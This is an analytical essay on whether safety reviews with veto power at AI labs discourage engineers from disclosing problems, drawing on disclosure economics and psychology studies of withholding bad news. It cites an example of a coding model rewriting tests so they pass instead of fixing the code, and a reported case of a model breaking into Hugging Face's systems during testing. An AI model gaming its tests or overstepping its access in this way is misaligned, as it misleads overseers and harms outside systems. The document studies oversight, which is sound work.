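# Whether adversarial safety reviews cause developers to hide problems

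## What a safety review is and how problems can fail to reach it

A safety review assesses whether an AI model is safe enough to train further, to use inside the company that built it, or to release to the public. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, hold these reviews at several points in a model's life. Some reviews are adversarial, meaning that the reviewer's job is to look for reasons not to go ahead. Some reviewers also have a veto, which lets them block or delay a release or a training run. Reviewers usually get much of their information from the people who built the model, who may have worked for months towards a release date that they could miss if they answer honestly. The review might therefore give staff a reason to keep quiet about the problems it is meant to find.

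Suppose an engineer is checking a coding model three weeks before its release. The model is supposed to repair a broken program until it passes a set of tests, but in 6 of 300 runs it leaves the program broken and rewrites the tests so that they pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a form of model misbehaviour, in which a model acts against what its developer or user intended. A review board that can stop the release meets in ten days. The engineer can tell the board today, spend the ten days on a fix and tell the board only if the fix fails, or decide that 2% is noise. Disclosure means telling the board about a known problem when nothing forces her to. Does the board's power to stop the release make her more likely to disclose, less likely, or neither?

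OpenAI said in a 2025 survey that METR had measured reward hacking in OpenAI's o3 model before the model's release. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the survey, is a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

### How a lab reviews a model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment, and adds incident response and disclosure. Testing continues throughout. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timetables for testing during training, before deployment and after deployment among the features that labs' policies share.

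OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes testing before release that starts with automated tests. Their scores are proxies, and a score above a level the company set in advance indicates that the model may have crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. Human experts may then attack the model, and outside organisations sometimes run slower and more expensive tests. The company doesn't decide on any single score but makes a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, so an observation that nobody submits can't affect the decision, however important it is.

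The thresholds belong to a safety framework, a public document in which a lab states which protections it will have in place at each level of capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model at the High level must have sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level must also have them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* put a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

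OpenAI's reviewing body is the Safety Advisory Group, a team of the company's own safety leaders. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group's advice can range from approving a deployment to asking for more tests or stronger protections. The company's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

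Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, centers on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months rather than with each model. However, a release that is significantly more capable than earlier models gets its own analysis. Company experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weak points in its methods and evidence. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what may go ahead.

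On paper, the powers at the two companies look like this:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewer | Safety Advisory Group recommends | Responsible Scaling Officer approves, together with the chief executive |
| Final decision | Chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Board | May reverse a decision | Learns of the decision afterwards; must approve if the case leans heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway |
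| Outside reviewers | Test or advise when OpenAI asks | Comment in public; compulsory only for "highly capable" models with a heavily redacted report |

Where Anthropic's board must give approval, so must its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose part of the board. The trust can also ask for an outside review at any time. Otherwise, outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. A model counts as "highly capable" once it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or once automated research has dramatically sped up AI progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary of the policy by the research institute GovAI, calls this a very high bar.

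The public sees a system card, which a lab publishes with a model to describe the tests and their results. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say on what goes into its system cards, including outsiders' findings. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging every redaction, meaning any information removed before publication, and to showing the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Sharing it with employees may matter more for the engineer's problem than the outside review does, because those colleagues could notice what the report leaves out.

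Safety review procedures are still changing. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A day earlier, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) had relayed a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its internal risk-testing team in July. OpenAI disputes that and says the team remains.

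### Four properties that people run together

Arguments about "independent review" or "tough review" tend to bundle several things that can vary separately.

Reviews differ in timing. A late review takes place when the work is nearly finished and delay is expensive, as in the engineer's case. An early review might take place before a training run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

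Reviewers also differ in how much power they have. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only gives advice, while Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve a release. The difference is smaller in practice than in the documents, because an adviser can stop a release if the chief executive always follows their advice, and an officer who has never refused anything may not be able to stop one.

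Some reviewers are embedded, which means they work inside the developer with access close to that of its staff, whether or not the developer employs them. OpenAI has begun to host reviewers from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all outside organisations, at one of its secure sites. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) sets out the terms.

A reviewer is independent if their pay, job and right to publish do not depend on the developer. Most reviewers meet this definition only in part. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offered to pay all its outside assessors regardless of their findings, but also reviewed and approved what they published. Anthropic bars outside reviewers with a financial interest in the company and wants none whose revenue depends entirely on it and similar companies. Funding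 from outside the industry helps because labs cannot withhold it. This applies to whatever part of METR's funding comes from such sources; METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Huo (2026) reported doubts about both the field's independence and the state of its science in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

The four properties can occur in any combination. METR's staff at OpenAI are embedded outsiders. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an insider with a power to approve that METR's staff don't have. A consultancy whose only client is the lab is outside it but depends heavily on it. The outside reviewer in Anthropic's policy is required to be independent, but is only advisory and comes in rather late. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board, after the executives have approved it, and has 30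 days to comment. If a lab's staff say less about problems after it sets up an independent, late, blocking review, any of those three properties could be the reason.

### Four ways a problem fails to reach the reviewer

A problem can fail to reach a safety review because nobody was looking for it. During a test in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names the incident as one of two developments that showed the growing risks. Monitoring was not running on the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported. On that account, nobody hid the problem, because nobody had seen it. OpenAI has since made a new kind of monitoring mandatory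 for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% extra computing.

A milder version is to look for problems with weak tests. According to the published history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk small and had noted the gap in an internal report. An engineer who suspects that a longer test would reveal more cheating can also choose not to run it.

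Sometimes people see the problem but nobody writes it down. The engineer mentions the six runs to a colleague, changes a setting, sees the cheating stop and moves on. She may be short of time or consider it an ordinary bug. A reviewer will never learn of it from documents, but might by asking the right person the right question in an interview.

Sometimes a problem is recorded but nobody passes the record on. The six runs are in a team's log, but the board never receives it. Labs have built channels for passing on such information. Anthropic lets staff report anonymously to a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and promises to protect them from retaliation. But that channel is for possible breaches of the policy, and a model that cheats in 2% of runs does not obviously breach it.

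There is a little testimony about what discourages people from disclosing problems. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post from 2025, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who had met pushback on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. Another former employee found it much harder to publish a policy problem without also publishing a solution. But Leo Gao of OpenAI said that the company published most of its research on such risks, and the post attributes most unpublished safety work to mundane causes such as lack of time. All of this concerns public disclosure, which is a bigger step than telling an internal board. Still, the engineer three weeks before release also has a problem without a solution.

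Finally, people can pass a problem on in softened words. The engineer writes that the model rewrote the tests in 6 of 300 runs. Her team's summary mentions "occasional non-standard test handling". The slide for the board lists "minor known issues, mitigation under way". Nobody has lied, because each person only shortened the version they received. This can happen at every layer of reporting, and directors are at the last one. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the board's Safety and Security Committee on the evaluations of major releases. Softening is probably the hardest of these failures to prove afterwards, because the paperwork shows that the reviewer knew about the problem.

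### Why a low count is ambiguous

Let N be the number of real problems in a model. Let *s* be the share that somebody finds, *w* the share of those that somebody writes down, *p* the share of those that somebody passes on, and *c* the share of those that arrive in words clear enough for the reviewer to recognise. The number of problems that the reviewer learns of is then

R = N × *s* × *w* × *p* × *c*

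In an invented example, a candid lab has 10 problems and keeps 80% of them at each of four steps, so its board hears of about 4 (10 × 0.41). A quiet lab has 64 problems and keeps half at each step, so its board also hears of 4 (64 × 0.0625). If the quiet lab then raises the share it keeps at each step from 50% to 60%, its board hears of about 8, although the model has not changed. A manager who treats the count as a measure of danger will conclude that things are getting worse and may well punish staff for the improvement.

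A low count of reported problems can mean that there are few problems or that staff aren't reporting them. Checking the reports against independently gathered evidence can help show which is true. If outside testers working without the staff's help find ten problems, and the staff had already reported eight of them, a low count is probably good news. If the staff had reported only one, it is not. Both groups can miss the same problems, so the comparison is not conclusive. It is also less useful when reviewers depend on the staff for their evidence. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the nonpublic part of its evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. A lab could also track how it first learns of each incident. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, escalation by employees, complaints from users, and notice from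 regulators or the press among the possible channels. If a lab keeps learning from the press what its engineers already knew, problems are going unreported inside the lab, whatever the count.

### The rival hypotheses

Reviewers in hospitals, airlines, a space agency, factories, banks and nuclear plants have had different powers, and their records are relevant to three competing answers to the engineer's question.

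One hypothesis is that staff disclose less to a board that can veto a release. The board can stop a release only over a problem it knows about, so telling it about one is risky, especially close to the release date. If this is right, we would expect staff to tell a reviewer less once the reviewer gains the power to block a release, and more when admitting a problem has milder consequences for them. We would also expect investigators to find, after a failure, that people knew about the problem and kept it from the reviewer in particular.

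The opposite hypothesis is that a veto increases disclosure. Speaking up takes effort and annoys colleagues, and few people will bother if the listener can do nothing. A reviewer with a veto can also refuse to sign off until the answers are complete. If this is right, staff should stop reporting problems to a reviewer without power, and should say afterwards that they saw no point in it.

Problems may also fail to reach the reviewer for reasons unrelated to the veto. Perhaps nobody ran the test, the cheating had gone on for so long that it looked normal, or a manager two levels up cut the sentence about the problem to save space. If so, problems should go missing at about the same rate whatever powers the reviewer has, and removing the veto would make reviews somewhat less safe without making developers more candid. The Hugging Face incident, as OpenAI describes it, fits this explanation.

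These can all be true in different places, and the first two can be true in the same place. A veto might make the engineer less willing to volunteer the six runs but make the board much better at extracting them, so that disclosure falls and the board still knows more. An account of each case should therefore cover both what people volunteered and what the reviewer ended up knowing. The most useful cases are the few in which the reviewer's power changed and little else did.

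## When it pays a developer to disclose a problem

Whether a veto makes the engineer less likely to disclose a problem depends on how much she expects to lose by disclosing it and how much by staying silent. We can compare the two with a small model that treats the developer as one person who cares only about these losses. This assumption is unrealistic, but it shows which changes to a review would sway someone who had no other reason to be honest. All the numbers are illustrative.

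### The disclosure inequality

If a developer discloses a problem it knows about, the reviewer blocks the release with probability *v*, and the resulting delay causes the developer a loss of *C*. Managers and colleagues also blame the developer, which adds a loss of *B* whether or not the reviewer blocks the release. The expected loss from disclosure is therefore *vC* + *B*.

If the developer conceals the problem, nothing happens unless it surfaces, which it does with probability *q*. An outside tester might find it, for example, or a customer might complain. The developer then pays for the delay and the blame anyway, plus a penalty *P* for having concealed the problem. Disclosure pays when

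*vC* + *B* < *q*(*C* + *B* + *P*)

Let *C* = 100, *v* = 0.6, *B* = 10 and *P* = 50. Disclosure costs 70, and concealment costs 160 if the problem surfaces, so disclosure pays only if *q*, the chance that someone else notices the problem, exceeds 70/160, or about 0.44. A developer who thinks that chance is one in three would therefore conceal the problem.

In this model, a veto discourages disclosure if nothing else changes. If the reviewer could only advise, and the advice stopped one release in ten (*v* = 0.1), the threshold for *q* would fall to 0.125. But a reviewer who can refuse to sign off can also demand the test logs, which makes a hidden problem more likely to surface. If the veto raised *q* from 0.1 to 0.5, a developer who would hide a problem from an adviser would disclose it to a reviewer with a veto. Either of the rival hypotheses about vetoes can therefore follow from the same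 inequality, depending on how much the veto raises *q*.

Removing the blame for those who disclose lowers the threshold from 0.44 to 0.375. The improvement is small because most of the cost of disclosure is the delay. Early review lowers the threshold much further. If a delay costs 10 at an early stage, while a problem found late still costs 100, disclosure costs 0.6 × 10 + 10 = 16 and the threshold falls to 0.10.

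The ranking can change for an individual engineer, whose losses differ from the company's. She might lose 5 from a delay, perhaps part of a bonus, but bear the full blame of 10 and the full penalty of 50. Her threshold starts at 0.20. Cutting her loss from the delay to a tenth lowers it only to 0.16, while removing the blame lowers it to 0.05. Early review may therefore be necessary for a company to disclose problems, but its staff mainly need protection from blame.

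### The choice not to look

This section has so far assumed that the developer knows about the problem, but often it must first decide whether to test for one. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the AI model has a problem, *q* is 0.5, and a test that always finds the problem costs 2. A developer that doesn't run the test has concealed nothing, so it doesn't pay *P*.

Skipping the test has an expected cost of 0.3 × 0.5 × (100 + 10) = 16.5. Running it has an expected cost of 2 + 0.3 × 70 = 23, because a developer who finds a problem at these odds does best to disclose it. The developer therefore prefers not to test, even though it would disclose a problem if it found one. With early review, the expected cost of testing falls to 2 + 0.3 × 16 = 6.8, so the developer runs the test.

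A harsher penalty for concealment doesn't help. If *r* is the chance of a problem and *k* the cost of the test, looking pays only when

*k*/*r* + *vC* + *B* < *q*(*C* + *B*)

The threshold at which the developer looks for problems does not depend on *P*. Raising *P* tenfold, to 500, lowers the threshold for disclosing a known problem from 0.44 to 0.11, but the developer still looks only if *q* exceeds 0.70.

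| Arrangement | Cost of disclosing | Discloses a known problem if *q* exceeds | Looks for problems if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late review, blame | 70 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Late review, no blame for disclosure | 60 | 0.375 | 0.61 |
| Early review, blame | 16 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Early review, no blame for disclosure | 6 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Under late review with blame, a developer who estimates *q* to be between 0.44 and 0.70 discloses every problem it knows about but tries to avoid finding many. Punishing only concealment can therefore give developers a reason not to look for problems.

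One remedy is to extend the penalty to developers who skipped a test they should have run. A developer who didn't look would then expect to lose 0.3 × 0.5 × 160 = 24, slightly more than one who looked. However, someone would have to list the required tests in advance, and the list couldn't include tests for problems nobody had thought of.

### When silence reveals bad news

In the model, a reviewer draws no conclusions from a developer's silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied buyers who do draw conclusions from a seller's silence. A seller has a box that could hold from 0 to 100 apples. Buyers know he has counted them and can't lie, although he can be vague. If he says the box holds at least six, they conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If he says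 nothing, they conclude the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the exact number, even when it is low.

A review board could copy these buyers by assuming the worst about every question the developer doesn't answer. A developer whose model cheats in 2% of runs would then have a reason to disclose that rate, since the board might otherwise assume 50%.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a regulated firm facing a regulator, selects the evidence that a decision-maker sees. In his proof, a salesman can always tell the exact truth, so he will choose another report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the product as the truth would. But a rational buyer's opinions must be right on average. If some reports made the buyer's opinion too high, others would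 have to make it too low, and in those cases the salesman would have told the truth instead. So in equilibrium, when each side is responding as well as it can to the other, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the buyer's decision.

Milgrom noted that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Grossman assumed that sellers can make statements, and buyers can check them, at no cost. A safety board can check a claim that the model passed a test, but it would usually struggle to check that the team ran no other tests.

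The board also has limited time. In a variation of Milgrom's game, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, and in one equilibrium the salesman presents the most favourable ones. A board that sees twelve slides in an hour is in a similar position. It can infer that the results it hasn't seen are no better than the worst one it has seen, but it can't tell how much worse they are.

Developers also have less reason to disclose exact figures when a board can only approve or block a model. Grossman's buyers can pay a little more for each extra apple, so every seller with a slightly better box wants to prove it. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) notes that full disclosure may not occur when the listener has only a finite set of actions. Suppose that a model is equally likely to cheat in 1%, 2% or 5% of runs, and that the board approves if it expects a rate of 3% or less. If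 every developer reports "at most 5%", the board expects about 2.7% and approves. A developer whose model cheats in 1% of runs gains nothing by being more precise, and one whose model cheats in 5% gets an approval it would have been refused if it had reported the exact figure. If the board could attach conditions to an approval, and attached fewer for lower rates, developers with lower rates would have a reason to report them exactly.

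### When ignorance is a good excuse

Grossman's argument predicts that all sellers will disclose voluntarily. A central question in Dranove and Jin's review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), is why some don't. Dye gave an influential answer in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), where he asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not harm the firm's future earnings. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report, so a manager with bad news can pass for one who knows nothing.

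How much bad news can hide this way depends on how common real ignorance is. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, worked out the point at which a manager switches from silence to disclosure. Let *u* be the probability that a developer has no test result, and suppose that results range from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), all equally likely. A developer stays silent if its result is below a threshold *t*, which solves

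*u*(50 − *t*) = (1 − *u*) × *t*²/200

If half of developers have no result, *t* is about 41. The average quality of all silent developers, whether they have no result or are hiding one, is then also 41, so a developer with a result of 41 gains nothing by disclosing it. If only a tenth have no result, *t* falls to 24. As *u* approaches zero, so does *t*, which leads back to Grossman's conclusion that every developer discloses.

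An engineer at an AI lab can plausibly claim not to have known about a problem. A board that hears nothing about reward hacking can't easily tell whether the engineer found none, found some or didn't check. The lab could make the claim less plausible by requiring particular tests and automatically recording that each one ran, even if the record left out the results.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) fits these theories into one framework by treating ignorance as an extreme disclosure cost. The listener doesn't know how much disclosure would cost the other side. Lower costs lead to more disclosure, as in the inequality, but everyone may disclose even at a positive cost if very bad outcomes are common enough, because the listener would take silence to mean a disaster. In a sample of earnings forecasts, Bertomeu and colleagues also found that managers volunteered a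 substantial amount of bad news, which the classic models without random costs rule out.

### Incentives to find out

Rules about disclosure also change how much people investigate. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, compared voluntary with mandatory disclosure. When disclosure is voluntary, people have too much incentive to acquire information, since they can disclose good results and withhold bad ones. Requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable, but buyers may need to be allowed to stay silent, or they won't investigate. Shavell also distinguished information that can raise the value of what is sold from information that only gives advance knowledge. A safety test gives the first kind, because the developer can use the result to repair the model.

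Shavell's result applies where buyer and seller know equally little before anyone investigates, so it may not support making labs disclose everything they find. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure does not give the ideal outcome when owners already know more about their assets than buyers do. Developers are in that position, because an engineer who has watched a model for months has a fair idea of which tests it would do badly on.

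Suspicion can also push a developer to test more. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a model by Henry (2009) in which a researcher decides how much costly research to do. If the audience can't see how much he did, it suspects him of reporting selectively, and he may do extra research to overcome this. Henry's researcher needs good evidence to persuade anyone, whereas the developer in the small model prefers not to look because it can proceed without evidence. A board that approves nothing without test results would put the developer in the researcher's position, although the board might then see only the better results.

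### Penalties and safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from some penalties if they report a problem themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, found two advantages to letting offenders report themselves to an authority that would otherwise catch only some of them. The authority saves the effort of detecting those who report. Those offenders also bear less risk, because their sanction no longer depends on whether they are caught.

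A safe harbour can encourage disclosure without removing the whole penalty. In the small model at *q* = 0.5, a developer that conceals a problem loses either 0 or 160, which averages 80. If disclosing the problem meant a guaranteed loss of 79, disclosure would be the better choice, and the developer would still have almost as much reason to avoid causing problems in the first place.

In a safety review, no one can waive the delay that disclosure causes. At *q* = 0.3, the developer's expected loss is 48 from concealing a problem and 60 from the delay alone, so the developer would be better off staying silent even if it faced no blame. To make disclosure the better choice, the lab would have to reduce the loss from the delay or make hidden problems more likely to surface.

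Self-reporting also requires offenders to know what they did. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, examined why a firm might prefer not to know. A firm that is liable for its employees' crimes has a reason to monitor them, because monitoring deters some crimes. But monitoring also produces evidence of the crimes that still occur, which the authorities may use against the firm.

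Suppose that employees commit ten offences, the authorities detect two, and the firm is fined 100 for each, or 200 in total. Monitoring its employees would prevent three offences but let the authorities detect half of the remaining seven, raising the total to 350. Doubling the fine would make monitoring even less attractive, because monitoring would then add 300 to the firm's fines instead of 150. In this example, the fine is the same however hard the firm tried to prevent the offence. Reducing it for firms that monitor and report would weaken the case against monitoring. A lab that keeps detailed records of its models' behaviour faces a similar choice if reviewers count every recorded incident against it.

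*Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) shows another way penalties can backfire. In the paper's model, a seller who is found to have withheld information must pay the buyer damages in proportion to the overpayment. Over a wide range of conditions, higher damages lead sellers to disclose less, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing. The result holds only if the expected damages are smaller than the overpayment and go to the buyer. A safety board gets no compensation when a lab deceives it, so the result is probably more relevant to a lab's customers.

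Even if a reviewer relies on its own tests, ordinary statistical tests often give the providers of non-compliant models an incentive to game them, according to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026).

### Keeping a reviewer at a distance

An embedded reviewer should find more hidden problems than one who visits, which raises *q* and makes concealment less attractive. But Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, showed that easier access to information about someone's performance can weaken that person's incentives by making threats harder to carry out.

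Suppose a reviewer has announced that she will block any model that rewrites its tests. If she works at a distance, she sees only that the model did so, and she blocks it. If she sits with the team, she also learns that the engineers were careful and that a repair is a few days away, so blocking seems pointless. The engineers can foresee this and work less hard to prevent the problem. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, extended the idea to candour, showing that cutting the flow of information can strengthen a person's incentive to reveal what he knows. The original 1995 argument depends on the reviewer being free to change her mind, so it would have less force where a lab publishes a threshold that she can't waive.

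*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) raises a different concern about independence. A company's board both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also closer monitoring, because the board knows more. Independent directors monitor more strictly, so the chief executive may tell them less. A board that is friendly to management can therefore be better for the company. A related paper by Adams and Ferreira, *Strong Managers, Weak Boards?*, found that a board may do best to commit itself to light monitoring so that the chief executive will share information.

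In the small model, a developer loses less by disclosing a problem if the reviewer helps repair it. If that help is worth 20 to the developer, the loss from disclosure falls from 70 to 50, and the threshold falls from 0.44 to 0.31. A reviewer who only passes judgment offers no such benefit. But the case for a friendly board is weaker if the board has other ways to learn what it needs. *Biased Boards* (2024) predicts that boards will be less friendly when they can get information more easily. If that carries over to AI labs, strict independence does more harm when the reviewer depends on the developer's account than when she can read the logs herself.

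### What the model omits

Many engineers would report the six runs whatever the value of *q*, because they think it right or don't want the model to harm anyone. A veto can encourage them to disclose. If the engineer who loses 5 from a delay and 10 from blame also values stopping a faulty release at 20, telling an adviser who stops one release in ten leaves her 8.5 worse off. Telling a reviewer who stops six in ten leaves her only 1 worse off. The more she cares about the outcome relative to the delay, the more the reviewer's power to stop a release encourages her to disclose.

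Loyalty may keep the engineer from disclosing a problem even when she thinks she should. She may be willing to take blame herself but not to bring it on a colleague who trained the model, or to make the whole team lose its release. Some people are also reluctant to deliver bad news even when they have nothing to lose, a tendency psychologists have studied in experiments. The engineer also has to guess *q*, since no one knows it. Field tests of pollution inspections give some evidence of how firms respond to more frequent checks.

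Treating the developer as a single actor overlooks conflicts of interest within the company. An engineer who hides a problem may have left by the time it surfaces, so that others face the consequences. An executive's bonus may depend on the release date. *Corporate Criminal Liability* treats the balance between sanctions on individuals and on the company as the central policy question for enforcement authorities. A lab faces a similar question when it writes rules for its own staff.

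The engineer can also wait. If she has an even chance of repairing the model before the board meets, and tells the board only if the repair fails, her team's expected loss from disclosure falls from 70 to 35. Someone who would never hide a problem permanently might still do this. The board would then hear only about the problems that were hardest to repair, and hear about them late. It wouldn't learn of any that the repair had only disguised.

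Finally, the inequality applies only if everyone agrees on what counts as a problem. An engineer who believes that cheating in 2% of runs is noise does not think she is concealing anything, so she will not think that either a safe harbour or a penalty applies to her. The board would have to ask for the raw count of those runs rather than let her decide whether it matters.

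## Experiments on withholding bad news and on being held to account

Psychologists call the reluctance to deliver bad news the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". People show it even when they didn't cause the news and have little to lose by passing it on.

### Reluctance with little at stake

Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser demonstrated the effect in 1970. As The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* recounts, they told participants they were there to compare deodorants. During the task, each participant heard that a man called Glenn Lester should call home at once for either very good or very bad news. An actor playing Lester then walked in.

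*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 participants told the recipient about the call. But 82% of those with good news told him it was good, while only 26% of those with bad news told him it was bad, even after he asked whether they knew anything else. Most people with bad news mentioned the call but left out that the news was bad, much as a developer can report "rewrote the tests in 6 of 300 runs" as "non-standard test handling".

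If the two groups were the same size, that gap amounts to a correlation of about 0.56 between the kind of news and whether people revealed it. Later experiments usually found a smaller effect. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, put the typical correlation at 0.3 to 0.4, so the kind of news accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation in people's behaviour. Dibble also replicated the effect with 165 pairs of women, one of whom had to tell the other her score on a fake test of social perception. Women with a low score to report waited longer before speaking, whether to a friend or a stranger. But Dibble measured these delays in seconds, so they don't show that anyone would withhold news of a problem for the ten days before a board meeting.

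### Fear or discomfort

People might withhold bad news because they are afraid of looking callous, or because they dislike upsetting someone. In 1987, Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tried to separate these explanations by having participants give test results to another person while believing that they either were or weren't visible to that person. Dibble reports that participants hesitated over a failing score only when they thought they were visible, which suggests that they were protecting their image.

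*It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017) found more support for private discomfort as a reason people are reluctant to share bad news. Students imagined that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam result and that the friend was asking about it. On a 7-point scale, their reluctance to share the result averaged 5.44 for a fail and 2.27 for a pass. Whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email made no difference, and fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of blame. However, the students didn't actually have to break any news, and a friend has little reason to blame someone who merely saw the score. Dibble suggested a meta-analysis to compare studies of what people do with studies of what they feel.

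A 1979 field experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, also fits poorly with the image explanation. Researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. When the message was important, people returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news in every city except Madrid. They would not have had to face the intended recipient whether they returned a card or kept it.

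Why people withhold bad news matters for how a lab designs its reporting channels. An anonymous form should help an engineer who is worried about how she looks, but may do little for one who hates to hurt a colleague and might find it easier to tell someone the news doesn't hurt. In a 1972 experiment that Head and colleagues describe, only half the participants passed on bad news to the person it concerned, while 85% told a bystander whether that person's news was good or bad. On this evidence, the second engineer would rather tell a reviewer with no stake in the release than the colleague who trained the model. But telling the bystander harmed nobody, whereas a board with a veto could block the colleague's release if she told it about the problem.

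Making it someone's job to deliver bad news may also help. In an experiment by Head and colleagues, students played middle managers who were instructed to pass on every budget decision to their subordinates. They delivered refusals in person more often than by phone or memo, although the researchers had expected them to choose a more distant method. The experiment couldn't show whether they would have withheld refusals without that instruction.

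### What employees keep from their bosses

An engineer who reports a problem to her managers is giving bad news to people with power over her. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries, and 34 had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. The most common of these issues were the performance of a colleague or boss (mentioned by 37.5% of the sample) and problems with how the organisation worked (35%). A man at a non-profit said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything".

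Twenty-six of the 34 said their co-workers also knew about the issue and were uncomfortable raising it. So if one engineer keeps quiet about a problem, a reviewer can't assume that another will mention it.

Thirty percent of the sample feared being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, and 27.5% feared damaging relationships they relied on. A quarter thought speaking up would change nothing. Another 22.5% feared for their job or promotion, and 20% didn't want to harm someone else. A veto could make speaking up seem less futile, but it would probably make the other worries worse, since colleagues have more to resent if the engineer's report blocks their release.

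These percentages are a rough guide at best. The interviewees were volunteers from part-time MBA classes who knew the study was about speaking to superiors. The researchers also counted anyone who had ever kept silent, so the figures don't show what share of problems goes unreported. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three later studies that provide better evidence on futility: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. They found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence.

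### Failing software projects

Staff on a software project often know about defects before the people who decide whether to continue. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001), participants considered whether they would report a troubled project. The researchers varied how much damage a failure would do and how much wrongdoing the participants saw.

*The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated this experiment almost exactly. As in the original, people who thought that someone ought to report the bad news felt more responsible for doing so, but only within the organisation. However, people who felt more responsible were more reluctant to report to someone in their chain of command, whereas in the original they were less reluctant. A lab therefore shouldn't count on a sense of responsibility to get the engineer to tell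 her manager about the six runs.

Lateness doesn't always make people less willing to report problems. Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, found that time urgency had an indirect effect on willingness to report. Their results suggest that managers could encourage reporting by stressing how little time remains to correct defects before delivery. A deadline may affect staff differently depending on whether they see it as their last chance to prevent harm or as the day their work is rewarded. Park and colleagues also found that a client's employees can be more likely to report a problem when an outside vendor is at fault, as long as the vendor can't hide the problem completely. An engineer may similarly be quicker to report a flaw in a tool her lab bought than in a model her team trained.

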